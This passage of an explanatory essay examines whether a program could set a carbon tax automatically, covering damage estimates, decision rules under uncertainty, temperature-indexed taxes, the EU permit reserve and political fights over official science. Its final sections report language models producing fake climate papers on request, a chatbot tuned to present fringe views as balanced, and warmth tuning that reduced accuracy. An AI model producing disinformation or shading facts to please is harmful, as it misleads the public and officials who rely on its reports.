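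Pielke (2025), a critic, says in *Too Big to Fail* that the correction by Bearpark and colleagues leaves losses that are not statistically different from zero throughout the century. That means the data can't rule out zero losses, though the best estimate for 2100 was still a loss of 23%.

The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had only just based its updated climate scenarios on the study, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The scenarios describe how climate change might affect the economy, and people can question them before acting on them.

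### What an automatic tax would have done

Suppose a law had required a program to tax emissions at $5 a tonne for every percentage point of world income that the latest peer-reviewed study projected would be lost by mid-century. This invented rule is much too crude for real use. In January 2025, the tax would have been $95 a tonne, and the cement company that can cut its emissions for $70 a tonne would have had good reason to start building its plant.

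The critiques appeared in August 2025, 16 months after the study. The tax would fall to $30 with the critics' figure of 6%, and the plant would lose money. It would still be profitable at $85, the tax based on the study's revised figure of 17%. But the law requires peer review, so after the retraction the program could use neither version and would have to go back to an older study.

A better program would combine many studies, which would make the jump smaller. It could also check the data and would easily spot a national income that falls by 90% in a year, but it would have more trouble detecting missing links between distant regions. Schötz and the PIK researchers still disagree about how much those links matter.

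Even if every number from Uzbekistan had been right, the rule would have set the carbon tax too high, because it counted the whole 19% loss as a benefit of cutting emissions. "The economic commitment of climate change" treats much of the mid-century loss as already unavoidable because of past emissions, and a tax can prevent only the part that depends on future emissions. The paper originally gave a 99% probability that losses would differ between emissions scenarios by 2050, and the correction lowered it to 90%.

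### Tipping points

A smooth damage function leaves out tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state and may not return when temperatures fall. Possible examples include loss of a large ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north.

Scientists can measure some of the changes that lead up to a threshold. Allan and colleagues report that ice sheets lost mass four times as fast in 2010–2019 as in 1992–1999. They think it very likely that people have contributed to the surface melting of Greenland's ice, but find only limited evidence of human influence on Antarctica's losses. These measurements do not show where a threshold is, or how quickly an ice sheet would shrink after crossing it.

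To include a tipping point, a program needs a probability and a cost. Suppose that crossing one would reduce world output by 20%. If 3°C of warming brings a 10% chance of this, the expected loss is 2% of output, on top of the 3.2% in the table. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.2%. The tax depends on how much emissions cuts reduce the chance of crossing the tipping point. If holding warming to 2°C lowers the chance from 10% to 2%, the cuts avoid an expected loss of 1.6% of output.

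In an expected-loss calculation, a 1% chance of losing 20% of output counts the same as a certain loss of 0.2%, which can make a disaster look manageable. People who care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average will want a higher tax, even if they accept the same probabilities.

### The future cost of clean technology

Even a program with a fixed temperature limit needs to know what clean technology will cost. Many forecasts use a learning curve, on which the cost falls by a fixed share, ℓ, every time the total amount ever produced doubles. After n doublings the cost is

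C = C₀ × (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

Suppose a clean fuel costs $100 today and competes with a fossil fuel that costs $40 and emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide. After five doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 10%, the clean fuel costs $59, and companies will switch to it only with a carbon tax of at least $38 a tonne. At a learning rate of 20%, it costs $33, and they will switch without a tax.

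Solar panels have a long price record, so the rate at which they got cheaper is fairly well known, though it may not continue. Cost forecasts are much less certain for technologies that have seen little production, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Optimists expect these to get cheaper as solar did, while sceptics point out that large plants built one at a time offer fewer chances to learn than factories making millions of identical panels.

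The cost of a technology also depends on policy, because a subsidy that increases production today makes the technology cheaper later. A program that assumes policy doesn't affect future costs will leave out this benefit and may recommend waiting for prices to fall, even though they fall only if someone buys the technology.

### Why more computing power won't settle it

Faster computers can run climate models in finer detail, which may eventually help them represent clouds. So far, better models have not narrowed the disagreement. The models used for the IPCC's 2021 report had higher resolution and better physics than the previous generation, but according to Allan and colleagues, their estimates of climate sensitivity varied more and were higher on average, because of a stronger cloud feedback. The IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C by combining several kinds of evidence.

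More observations would help, but some will take a long time to arrive. In a 2025 preprint, *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier tested how much scientists could learn by waiting. They chose a "true" sensitivity, used a simple climate model to generate artificial measurements of temperature and ocean heat, and checked how well a statistical method could recover the chosen value.

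When the true climate sensitivity was 3°C, measurements from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the range of estimates by 42%, and the range for warming by 2100 shrank from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. When the true sensitivity was about 5°C, the estimates still spanned 2.9°C at the end of the century. High sensitivity, the case where knowing would matter most, is the hardest to recognize because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and most of this century's warming comes from the faster part of the climate's response.

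These results come from one simplified model and one emissions path, so the exact figures could change. But the simulations Rovang cites show the same difficulty. Runs with sensitivities of 3°C and 4°C differed by less than 0.01°C in 2000, by 0.18°C in 2025 and by 1.3°C in 2300.

Some scientific inputs to a carbon tax are easier to estimate. Bauer and colleagues found that measurements could pin down the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, whether the true value was high or low. This would be very useful to a program with a high discount rate, which gives most weight to the next few decades. If the rate were low, the tax would still depend on the slower warming that comes later.

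Even a perfect temperature forecast would not settle the damage function. The earth last stayed 2.5°C or more above its 1850–1900 temperature over 3 million years ago, so economists have no record of how such a climate affects an economy.

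## How can a policy be chosen while the experts disagree?

A program that ran a carbon tax would have to set a rate every year, even if experts still disagreed about how sensitive the climate is or how much harm warming does. Its designers would need to give it a decision rule, a procedure for choosing a policy when nobody knows which experts are right. Several such rules exist, and they can lead to different policies from the same figures.

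### Three rules, three policies

The losses in this table are invented. Each is a percentage of world consumption and combines the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from the remaining warming.

| Policy | Loss in a mild climate | Loss in a severe climate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 6 |
| Strict | 5 | 5 |

Economists usually choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If the severe climate has a 20% chance, the weak policy's expected loss is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. The figure is 3.2% for the moderate policy and 5% for the strict one, so the program chooses the weak policy.

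This rule needs a probability for the severe climate, and specialists disagree about that probability. If it is p, the expected loss is 1 + 9p for the weak policy and 2.5 + 3.5p for the moderate one. The two are equal when p is about 27%. Above that, the program chooses the moderate policy, and above about 71% it chooses the strict one. Two specialists who put the chance at 20% and 30% would therefore get different policies from the program.

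A more cautious rule ignores probabilities and compares only the largest loss each policy could bring. That loss is 10% for the weak policy, 6% for the moderate one and 5% for the strict one, so the program picks the strict policy. People who can't agree on probabilities can still use this rule, but they would pay for the strict policy even if the severe climate had a one-in-a-million chance.

The program could also minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy for the climate that occurs. In the mild climate, the weak policy is best, and the regret is 1.5 points for the moderate policy and 4 for the strict one. In the severe climate, the strict policy is best, and the regret is 1 point for the moderate policy and 5 for the weak one. The program would choose the moderate policy because its regret never exceeds 1.5 points.

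When nobody knows which climate is more likely, giving each one equal weight can make the choice of policy depend on how the designers list the climates. With the two climates weighted equally, the moderate policy has the lowest expected loss, at 4.25%. If the designers had listed three versions of the severe climate, each with the same losses, equal weights would give severe climates a combined chance of 75%, and the program would choose the strict policy.

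The table doesn't show which rule is correct, because each rule reflects a different attitude to risk. If parliament approved every figure in the table but let the programmers choose the rule, the programmers would be choosing the climate policy.

### How a small chance of disaster can dominate

Adding a catastrophe with a 1% chance, and lowering the chance of the mild climate to 79%, can make the program switch from the weak policy to the moderate one, even though the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. If the catastrophe reduces consumption by 80% under the weak policy and 30% under the moderate one, the expected losses become 3.6% under the weak policy and 3.5% under the moderate one.

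In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that real climate calculations have this problem in a worse form, because nobody knows how bad the catastrophe could be or how unlikely it is. His argument starts with how people estimate rare events. On a bell curve of known width, an outcome six standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in a billion. But people have to estimate the width from past observations, and with only six observations, the chance rises to roughly one in a thousand. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme.

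He combined this with η, the measure of aversion to inequality and risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is one-tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 40% as much as the previous one to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, and the total stays finite. If each is one-third as likely, it adds a third more than the previous one, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

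Taken literally, Weitzman's argument implies that people today should give up almost anything to protect the future. He avoided that conclusion by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. The best policy then depends heavily on that value, possibly more than on the discount rate, and nobody knows what the value should be.

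He also offered some numbers. Across 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC cited in 2007, the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded averaged 7°C. Those studies left out the carbon that warming could release from thawing soils, so he adjusted them with a formula for feedback:

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

S is the sensitivity and g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. An earlier study estimated that the released carbon would add about 0.067 to g. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to about 11.5°C and 10°C to more than 22°C. Weitzman rounded these to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries if governments tightened policy only gradually. He called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

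These estimates now look too high. The IPCC's 2021 report implies roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, and the same adjustment raises that 5°C to about 7°C, compared with the earlier figure of 11.5°C. Even so, 7°C is far beyond any warming for which economists have evidence about damage.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose DICE model Weitzman's argument threatened, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) set out the case more fully and illustrated it with building codes. Engineers who plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. Planning for much rarer earthquakes usually changes that distance very little. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing as engineers planned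 for rarer earthquakes, to 200, 400, then 1,000 metres and beyond.

Nordhaus argued that the theorem gets this result because it assumes that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. On that assumption, people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance that it would hit the earth. He thought it more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies accept tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

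Nordhaus also looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Ice cores from Antarctica show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a warmer planet also releases carbon dioxide, so an estimate of sensitivity from this record is too high. He used that estimate, around 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, as a ceiling, which allows the calculation to converge on an answer.

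For evidence about economic collapse, he examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. His estimates for all the disasters in the data imply that each further halving of output was about one-nineteenth as likely as the last, which is far too rare for the total to grow without limit when η is 2. Among the very worst disasters, it was about one-fifth as likely, with a wide margin of error, so the total would still be finite, but only just. These were also national disasters, and a ruined country can get food and loans from abroad, which the whole world cannot.

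His objection about policy is harder to answer. The theorem covers only outcomes, not policies. If nothing we do can prevent the very worst outcomes, the future looks terrible under every policy, and those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. The risk of a catastrophe justifies a higher carbon tax only to the extent that the tax makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

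Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he said he cared more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used to express them. He would still find a 2% chance of warming above 10°C disturbing, even though his earlier figure was 5%. Assuming a ceiling on temperature would not help much either, he argued, because a civilization could collapse well below it. He answered the asteroid objection by noting that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare formula in his own model, so if it gave absurd answers for extreme losses, Nordhaus's moderate conclusions rested on it too. Weitzman also pointed out that changing how the DICE model combines consumption with climate damage leads to much stricter emissions cuts, even without uncertainty.

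Nordhaus has the stronger argument about whether expected losses are infinite. He concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date", but he also accepted that rare disasters can sometimes matter enormously. That is a problem for an automatic tax, because an optimizer that tests a few hundred possible climates might never draw the one-in-a-thousand case that would change its result. If its designers capped climate sensitivity at 5°C, it would never test a higher value.

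### Testing a policy against many models

The rules so far all take the possible climates as given and then compare policies. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making, which starts from the policies instead and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Robert Lempert says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. The method suits deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities.

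The method grew out of arguments at RAND about war simulations. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight a model could provide if they couldn't trust its predictions. One answer is that a model can show which assumptions a plan depends on.

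People with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the policies to compare and the facts they are unsure of. A computer then tests each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. An algorithm searches the results for a short description of the conditions under which a policy fails, such as "this tax misses its target when climate sensitivity exceeds 4°C and clean fuel stays expensive". People use that description to improve the policy, often by adding a step that takes effect if warning signs appear, and the computer tests it again.

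Applying this approach to the earlier table would mean looking at the range of probabilities over which each policy does best. Someone who thinks the severe climate has a 35% chance and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance can both accept the moderate policy without first settling their scientific dispute. Someone who is sure that the chance is 10% would still object.

An early climate study compared four policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both, and neither. The researchers simulated many energy producers that chose technologies partly by learning from one another's experience. Thirty inputs were uncertain, including the cost of new technology and the damage from climate change. The researchers kept 1,611 possible futures that matched the record from 1950 to 2000, though their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

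The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two policies. The combination usually had lower regret than the tax alone, except where new technology spread easily or climate damage was small. The tax alone was only slightly better in those cases, while the combination's advantage in the others was fairly large. The researchers then had an algorithm search for further futures that would contradict their conclusion, and it found no plausible ones.

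That makes the finding more persuasive than a single optimal tax from a single forecast. However, all 1,611 futures came from one simulation, so a mistake in its structure would appear in every one. The simulated tax fell back to its starting level in any recession, to reflect political pressure. Otherwise, the researchers assumed that later legislatures would follow the plan and did not examine how to make legislatures do so.

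Robustness also has several definitions. If parliament tolerates a regret of up to 2 points, only the moderate policy in the table qualifies as robust. If it tolerates any loss of up to 6% of consumption, the strict policy qualifies as well. The RAND researchers intended the computer to help people deliberate, not to rank the policies for them. An AI system could run the simulations, find the weak points and suggest repairs, but someone would need to tell it how much loss or regret is tolerable.

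### A tax that follows the thermometer

If experts can't agree now, a law could let later evidence set the tax. Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada, proposed tying it to measured temperature. In his original version, which Econlib, an economics website, quoted, the tax in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide is

tax = 20 × T

where T is how far the temperature of the tropical troposphere stands above a reference level, averaged over three years. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, reaching about 16 km up in the tropics. The formula gave a tax of $4.70 at the time.

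McKitrick developed the idea in a peer-reviewed paper, *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011), which argues that standard models produce a neat path of optimal prices only by assuming away many key uncertainties. His later pamphlet, *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, suggests starting the tax at about $10. He calculates that it could pass $200 by 2100 if the tropical troposphere warmed as fast as the highest IPCC projections. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British charity critical of mainstream climate policy, published the pamphlet, and McKitrick sits on its academic council. He wants the tax to replace other climate regulations and the revenue to fund cuts in other taxes.

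The formula is politically attractive because people who expect little warming can accept it as likely to keep the tax low, while those who expect rapid warming can accept it as likely to raise the tax soon. INET's *Breaking the climate change stalemate* presents it as a way for both camps to agree on a law without first agreeing on the science. McKitrick adds that companies would no longer gain by promoting forecasts they don't believe, since the tax would follow the temperature whatever they said.

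But the formula also has to convert warming into dollars, and the two camps disagree about how to do that too. At $20 a degree, the tax would not reach the EPA's 2023 figure of $190 a tonne until the tropical troposphere had warmed by 9.5°C. People who accept the EPA's figure would not get the tax they want even if the planet warmed as they feared. Parliament could raise the rate to $100 a degree, but then the sceptics would face a substantial tax from the start and might withdraw their support.

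The economist Robert Murphy made a related objection on the blog MasterResource. He argued that the tax on a tonne should match the harm the tonne does, and he saw no proper way to work that out from a given amount of measured warming. McKitrick replied that Murphy seemed to be comparing the tax with an ideal policy made by people with perfect information. Murphy reprinted the reply in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (2010). It is a fair defence against anyone who has a perfect formula in mind, but a weaker one against a policy such as the moderate one in the table, which needs no perfect information and doesn't wait for the damage to appear.

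### Warming that arrives late

The main drawback of any tax that follows temperature is delay. In the simulations Rovang cites, a sensitivity of 4°C instead of 3°C would raise a tax of $20 a degree by just $3.60 in 2025. Tropical air should warm somewhat more than the earth's surface, but the difference in the tax would still be only a few dollars when it would be most useful.

McKitrick replies that investors look ahead. A company planning a pulp mill cares about the tax ten years from now, when the mill will be running at full capacity, so it will study the best forecasts even if today's tax is low. He also chose the tropical troposphere because climate models predict it will warm earlier and more strongly than the surface.

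This works for the cement company, as long as it believes parliament will keep the formula, but not for a driver or for a power station that can burn either coal or gas this afternoon. They pay today's tax on today's emissions, and the carbon dioxide stays in the air after the tax has gone up. A higher tax in 2080 also can't restore an ice sheet that crossed a tipping point in 2060.

A tax that starts low and rises only if the climate proves severe would lose 1% of consumption in the mild climate, the same as the weak policy. In the severe climate, its loss would depend on how late the warning came. If it lost 6%, its worst regret would be 1 point, which is better than the moderate policy's 1.5. If it lost 9%, its worst regret would be 4 points, and parliament would have done better to choose the moderate policy at the outset.

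Natural variation makes the signal harder to read. El Niño heats the tropical air, and a large volcanic eruption can cool it for a year or two. A run of warm years that raised the three-year average by 0.2°C would add $4 to the tax, slightly more than the difference in tax between the two sensitivities. A longer average would smooth out these swings, but it would also make the tax respond even later.

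The temperature record is open to dispute too. The original formula averages the estimates of two research groups, RSS and UAH. Both calculate temperatures from radiation measured by satellites, and have to correct for changes in the satellites' orbits and instruments. If a correction raised the record by 0.1°C, every company would owe another $2 a tonne even though the climate had not changed. With billions of dollars at stake, some of the lobbying that McKitrick hopes to end would probably shift to these corrections.

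### Betting on the future tax

A market in forecasts might remove part of the delay. McKitrick credits his colleague Shi-Ling Hsu with the idea of letting companies buy contracts that cover the cost of the carbon tax up to 30 years ahead. A company that expects to emit a tonne in 2045 could buy a contract now and know what the tonne would cost. If scientists found good evidence that rapid warming was coming, traders would bid up the contracts before the temperature rose. McKitrick predicts the market would become "the world's most accurate climate model".

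Market prices seem likely to be most accurate for the next few years. A trader who is right about 2045 may have to wait until then to be paid, and many would rather put their money elsewhere. The price would also depend on forecasts of both climate and politics. If traders expect a tax of $80 in 2045 if the law survives, but think there is an even chance that parliament will have repealed it, the contract should trade at around $40. It should trade at the same price if they are certain that the law will survive but expect a tax of only $40.

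A government could go further and base today's tax on the price of these contracts, so that people would pay now for warming that traders expect later. That would answer the complaint about the driver and the power station, but it would also give polluters a reason to manipulate the market. A company that emits 10 million tonnes a year would save $100 million a year by pushing the tax down by $10 a tonne, so it could lose a lot of money on the trades and still come out ahead.

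### The European Union's automatic reserve

The EU's carbon market already has a rule that responds to new evidence without a fresh vote, though the evidence is a count of permits rather than a temperature. Under the market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019, officials calculate each year how many surplus permits are in circulation. The rule has two thresholds, which the German research institute Öko-Institut gives as 833 million and 400 million permits. If the surplus is above the upper threshold, the EU moves some of the permits it was going to auction into the reserve, which makes permits scarcer. If the surplus is below the lower threshold, the EU releases 100 million permits from the reserve.

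According to EcoPolitic's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* (2026), the rule is moving 190,494,202 permits into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. Since 2023, another rule has permanently cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million, removing more than 3 billion so far, including 270 million in January 2026.

The reserve doesn't need an estimate of climate sensitivity or a damage function. Politicians set the cap on emissions and the thresholds, and the formula only manages the surplus. Governments may have accepted the formula because it controls much less than a program that chose the carbon tax itself would.

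However, legislators have kept changing the reserve since they created it in 2015. They strengthened it in 2018, before it opened, and revised it again in 2023. In April 2026, after EU leaders raised concerns about high and volatile energy prices, the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. The Commission's announcement, *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026), describes the permits this would save as a buffer that could support the market later.

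The European Parliament voted to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold to 650 million (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). The member states wanted to suspend cancellations until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). In October the two sides settled on 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The member states still had to adopt it formally (Adnkronos, *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*).

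The change lets the reserve keep up to 300 million more permits, enough for three annual releases of 100 million, but puts none of them on the market now. In Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*, Ondřej Knotek, a Czech member of the European Parliament who voted for the change, called it small and cosmetic and expected no marked effect on prices soon. Supporters think the extra permits may be useful after the mid-2030s, when the falling cap could make permits very scarce.

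Campaigners see it as weakening the market's strongest tool. Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) argues that the market still has a "massive and structural oversupply" and that a future shortage is hypothetical. The member states say that the cancellations have restored the balance between supply and demand. Both sides can look up the same official count of permits but disagree about how many is too many.

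The reserve shows that governments will let a formula move hundreds of millions of permits, but will change the formula when its results become inconvenient. As part of a wider review already under way, the Commission proposed in July 2026 to lower the reserve's main thresholds by 4% a year from 2029. The October deal also calls for considering a gradual cut in the new cancellation threshold. A cement company can work out how the reserve would respond to any surplus under today's rules, but those rules will be revised long before a plant it is considering building would close.

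## Who decides which science the machine uses?

A government can lower a carbon tax without changing the law or the program that sets the tax, by changing one of the numbers the program uses. Suppose the program charges $60 a tonne when climate sensitivity is entered as 3°C. If the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide rises with the square of the sensitivity, a new official figure of 2°C lowers the tax to about $27 without a vote in parliament. A minister could get that figure by appointing a different panel of experts. If the program relies on a language model to read the research, the company that built the model could also shift the figure, as could an official who repeatedly tells the model that 3°C is too high.

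### How the American government changed its official science

An American program would probably have taken its figures from the federal government. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump disbanded the group of agencies that calculated the federal social cost of carbon and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. If Congress had tied a carbon tax to the federal estimate, the program would have had no number to use.

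Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions to write a review of climate science, which the Energy Department published in July. One was Ross McKitrick, who proposed the tax that follows measured temperature. Two others, John Christy and Roy Spencer, produce the UAH satellite record, one of the two temperature records his formula would average. The other two were the climate scientist Judith Curry and the physicist Steven Koonin.

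The five accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argue that many climate models exaggerate the warming, that estimates of climate sensitivity based on measurements are lower than those from models, and that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend. Extra carbon dioxide also helps crops grow. They conclude that warming may do less economic harm than commonly believed, and that very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They add that American cuts alone would have too small a direct effect on the world's climate to detect. They think the social cost of carbon depends so heavily on its assumptions that it provides little independent information.

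The choice of discount rate is a serious concern, since changing it by one percentage point can nearly triple the estimated social cost of carbon, but this is a reason to publish a range of estimates. A cost-benefit calculation that leaves the social cost out treats the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide as zero, which almost nobody in the dispute believes.

More than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded in September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the evidence separately that month and concluded that the harm greenhouse gases do to health and welfare is beyond scientific dispute. A program can't settle this disagreement by counting signatures, because five authors could be right and 85 wrong.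 It would have to check the claims one by one, as the critics did, or rely on someone who had.

In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The department had already dissolved the group. The judge ruled on procedure and did not assess the science, but the ruling suggests that ordinary administrative law offers the scientific inputs some protection, though it works slowly.

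The Environmental Protection Agency had meanwhile moved to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles. Its July 2025 proposal drew on the review by the five researchers. When the agency completed the repeal in February 2026, it relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington within days. A statute ordering a program to use the best available science would therefore be weaker protection than it sounds, because a government that can reinterpret the law doesn't need to win the scientific argument.

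### The dispute over the IPCC

A country that distrusted its own ministries could require its AI system to use the IPCC's latest assessment. Governments influence the IPCC too, because its member countries decide by consensus when to publish its reports.

The next UN climate assessment is late because governments can't agree on its timing. In early 2025 they met in Hangzhou, China, without the United States. According to TAG24's *UN issues urgent warning as US representatives skip out*, American officials declined to comment on reports that Washington had pulled its delegation. Many rich countries, and many poorer ones exposed to warming, wanted all three parts of the assessment out before the 2028 "stocktake", when governments review their progress. India, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected that this would rush the work. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*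 reports that the meeting ran more than a day over time and ended with permission to start work but no deadline.

The argument then spread from the IPCC's meetings to the UN climate talks. At Bonn in June 2026, Fiji's chief delegate accused unnamed countries of trying to delete references to the IPCC from draft texts. Japan Today's *Nations allege 'attacks' on science at key climate talks* cites an independent bulletin, which reported that Saudi Arabia opposed asking the IPCC for regular updates and that India suggested deleting a mention of "irreversible changes".

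By the COP31 summit in November, the date of the report had become an issue in the main negotiations. In *Fight over climate science intensifies at COP31*, Perry and Mivielle quote the EU official Diana Acconcia as saying that some parties were "trying to undermine what science is telling us". Those who want to wait until 2029 reply that developing countries need more time to digest thousands of technical pages. That is a reasonable concern for a government with few climate specialists, but the small island states and the least developed countries, which together have more than 70 members, support publication in 2028. Several negotiators told Perry and Mivielle that some governments fear the new findings would expose how far their policies fall short.

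If a tax adjusts automatically to a scientific report, delaying the report by a year changes how much companies pay. Suppose the law ties the $60 tax to the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, and the next report raises that estimate from 3°C to 3.5°C. The tax would rise to about $82 a tonne. Publishing the report in 2029 instead of 2028 would save a company that emits 10 million tonnes a year about $220 million, even if the findings were the same.

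Countries also disagreed about which documents count as science. In September the UN Environment Programme published a report on how to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C. UA.News' *Scientists defend UN report on 1.5°C overshoot at COP31* reports that the Arab Group, led by Saudi Arabia, said the report had not been peer-reviewed, while a bloc that includes India and China wanted no references to reports from outside the UN climate process. Debra Roberts, one of the report's coordinators, replied that 44 authors had written it and 44 other experts had reviewed it. She said that, unlike with an IPCC assessment, governments had not reviewed the results. A law telling a program to use only peer-reviewed science would need to specify whether this kind of expert review is enough, and lobbyists would try to influence the wording.

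In the summit's closing days, a Saudi delegate complained that the IPCC dismisses carbon capture, the technology for trapping carbon dioxide from chimneys or the air, as "greenwashing". ABC Color's *Arabia Saudí cuestiona al grupo de expertos climáticos* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should have every solution available and choose according to their circumstances. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions did include carbon capture in many of its scenarios. But the cost of carbon capture is disputed, and a carbon tax depends partly on that cost.

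The IPCC planned to discuss its timetable again at an online meeting in early December. An AI system might avoid the delay by reviewing new studies every month without waiting for governments to agree. Buck and colleagues regard the IPCC's choices about AI as political as well as technical. A country that switched to an automatic review would avoid other governments' vetoes but would depend on whoever built the system.

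### What a developer can change

An optimizer like the ones connected to GCAM can read its climate inputs from a file. An official can open the file, see that climate sensitivity is set to 3°C and find out who last edited it. A language model has no such entry, because its answer depends on billions of numerical settings. Its developer can change that answer at several stages, and no single line would show the change.

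The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so claims that appear often and in many forms become more likely in its answers. Developers choose the collection, and they may filter out some sources or repeat others. Next, during tuning, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more common. The developer can also attach standing instructions to every request, such as an order to present several viewpoints on controversial topics, and can change those instructions in minutes.

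Training a model to improve one quality can damage another. Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, reports that when researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained models to sound warmer, the models became less accurate. Models trained the same way to be colder and more direct stayed as accurate or improved slightly, which suggests that warmth caused the drop. The researchers also found that a chatbot could pass the standard checks and still give people wrong information in real conversations. An update that makes a model friendlier could therefore change the scientific advice a ministry receives, and the ministry might never ask its supplier about tone.

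Tuning more directly affected the climate answers of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Dessler, one of the organizers of the reply to the Energy Department, found that a new version treated climate change as a matter of perspective and cited discredited views alongside mainstream science. According to The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*, the developers acknowledged adjusting Grok to seem more politically neutral. The Trump administration had also begun using Grok in federal data analysis. A private company's idea of neutrality can therefore enter government work through a software update, though this doesn't show that Grok has influenced a climate rule, and later versions may answer differently.

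Governments can also influence developers. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House recommended removing references to climate change and misinformation from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risks. Developers could ignore the change, but those hoping for federal contracts would have had reason to pay attention to it.

People can also name a model as an author to suggest that a neutral machine examined the evidence and agreed with them. In 2025, a paper that rejected the mainstream account of global warming listed Grok 3 as its lead author, ahead of its human authors. AFP investigated the document and says in *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) that the paper wrongly dismissed the credibility of the IPCC's models. A language model will argue for almost any position if asked, so its name on a paper adds nothing to the evidence.

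In *EcoEval*, a benchmark presented at a 2025 workshop, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked eight commercial models to write tweets, newspaper articles and scientific papers about climate with invented data or false narratives. The models refused only 19% of the requests for papers that denied climate change, and 10% of those for papers that exaggerated it. Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half of all requests. These models are all now more than a year old, but easily produced fake papers would be a problem for any program that updates its damage function by reading whatever has recently appeared.

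### Do the models just repeat the consensus?

Sceptics worry instead that the models lean towards the mainstream view and make it look more certain than it is. Leigh Haugen made this case in an article that Judith Curry republished on her blog in October 2024. A language model learns from published text, most of which accepts that people are dangerously warming the planet, so it repeats that view and favours sources such as NASA and the IPCC. If the consensus were wrong, Haugen argues, the model would amplify the error while appearing impartial, and governments that relied on it would stop hearing objections. The rest of the article claims, without support, that wealthy elites invented the climate threat as a means of control, but the concern about published text doesn't depend on that claim.

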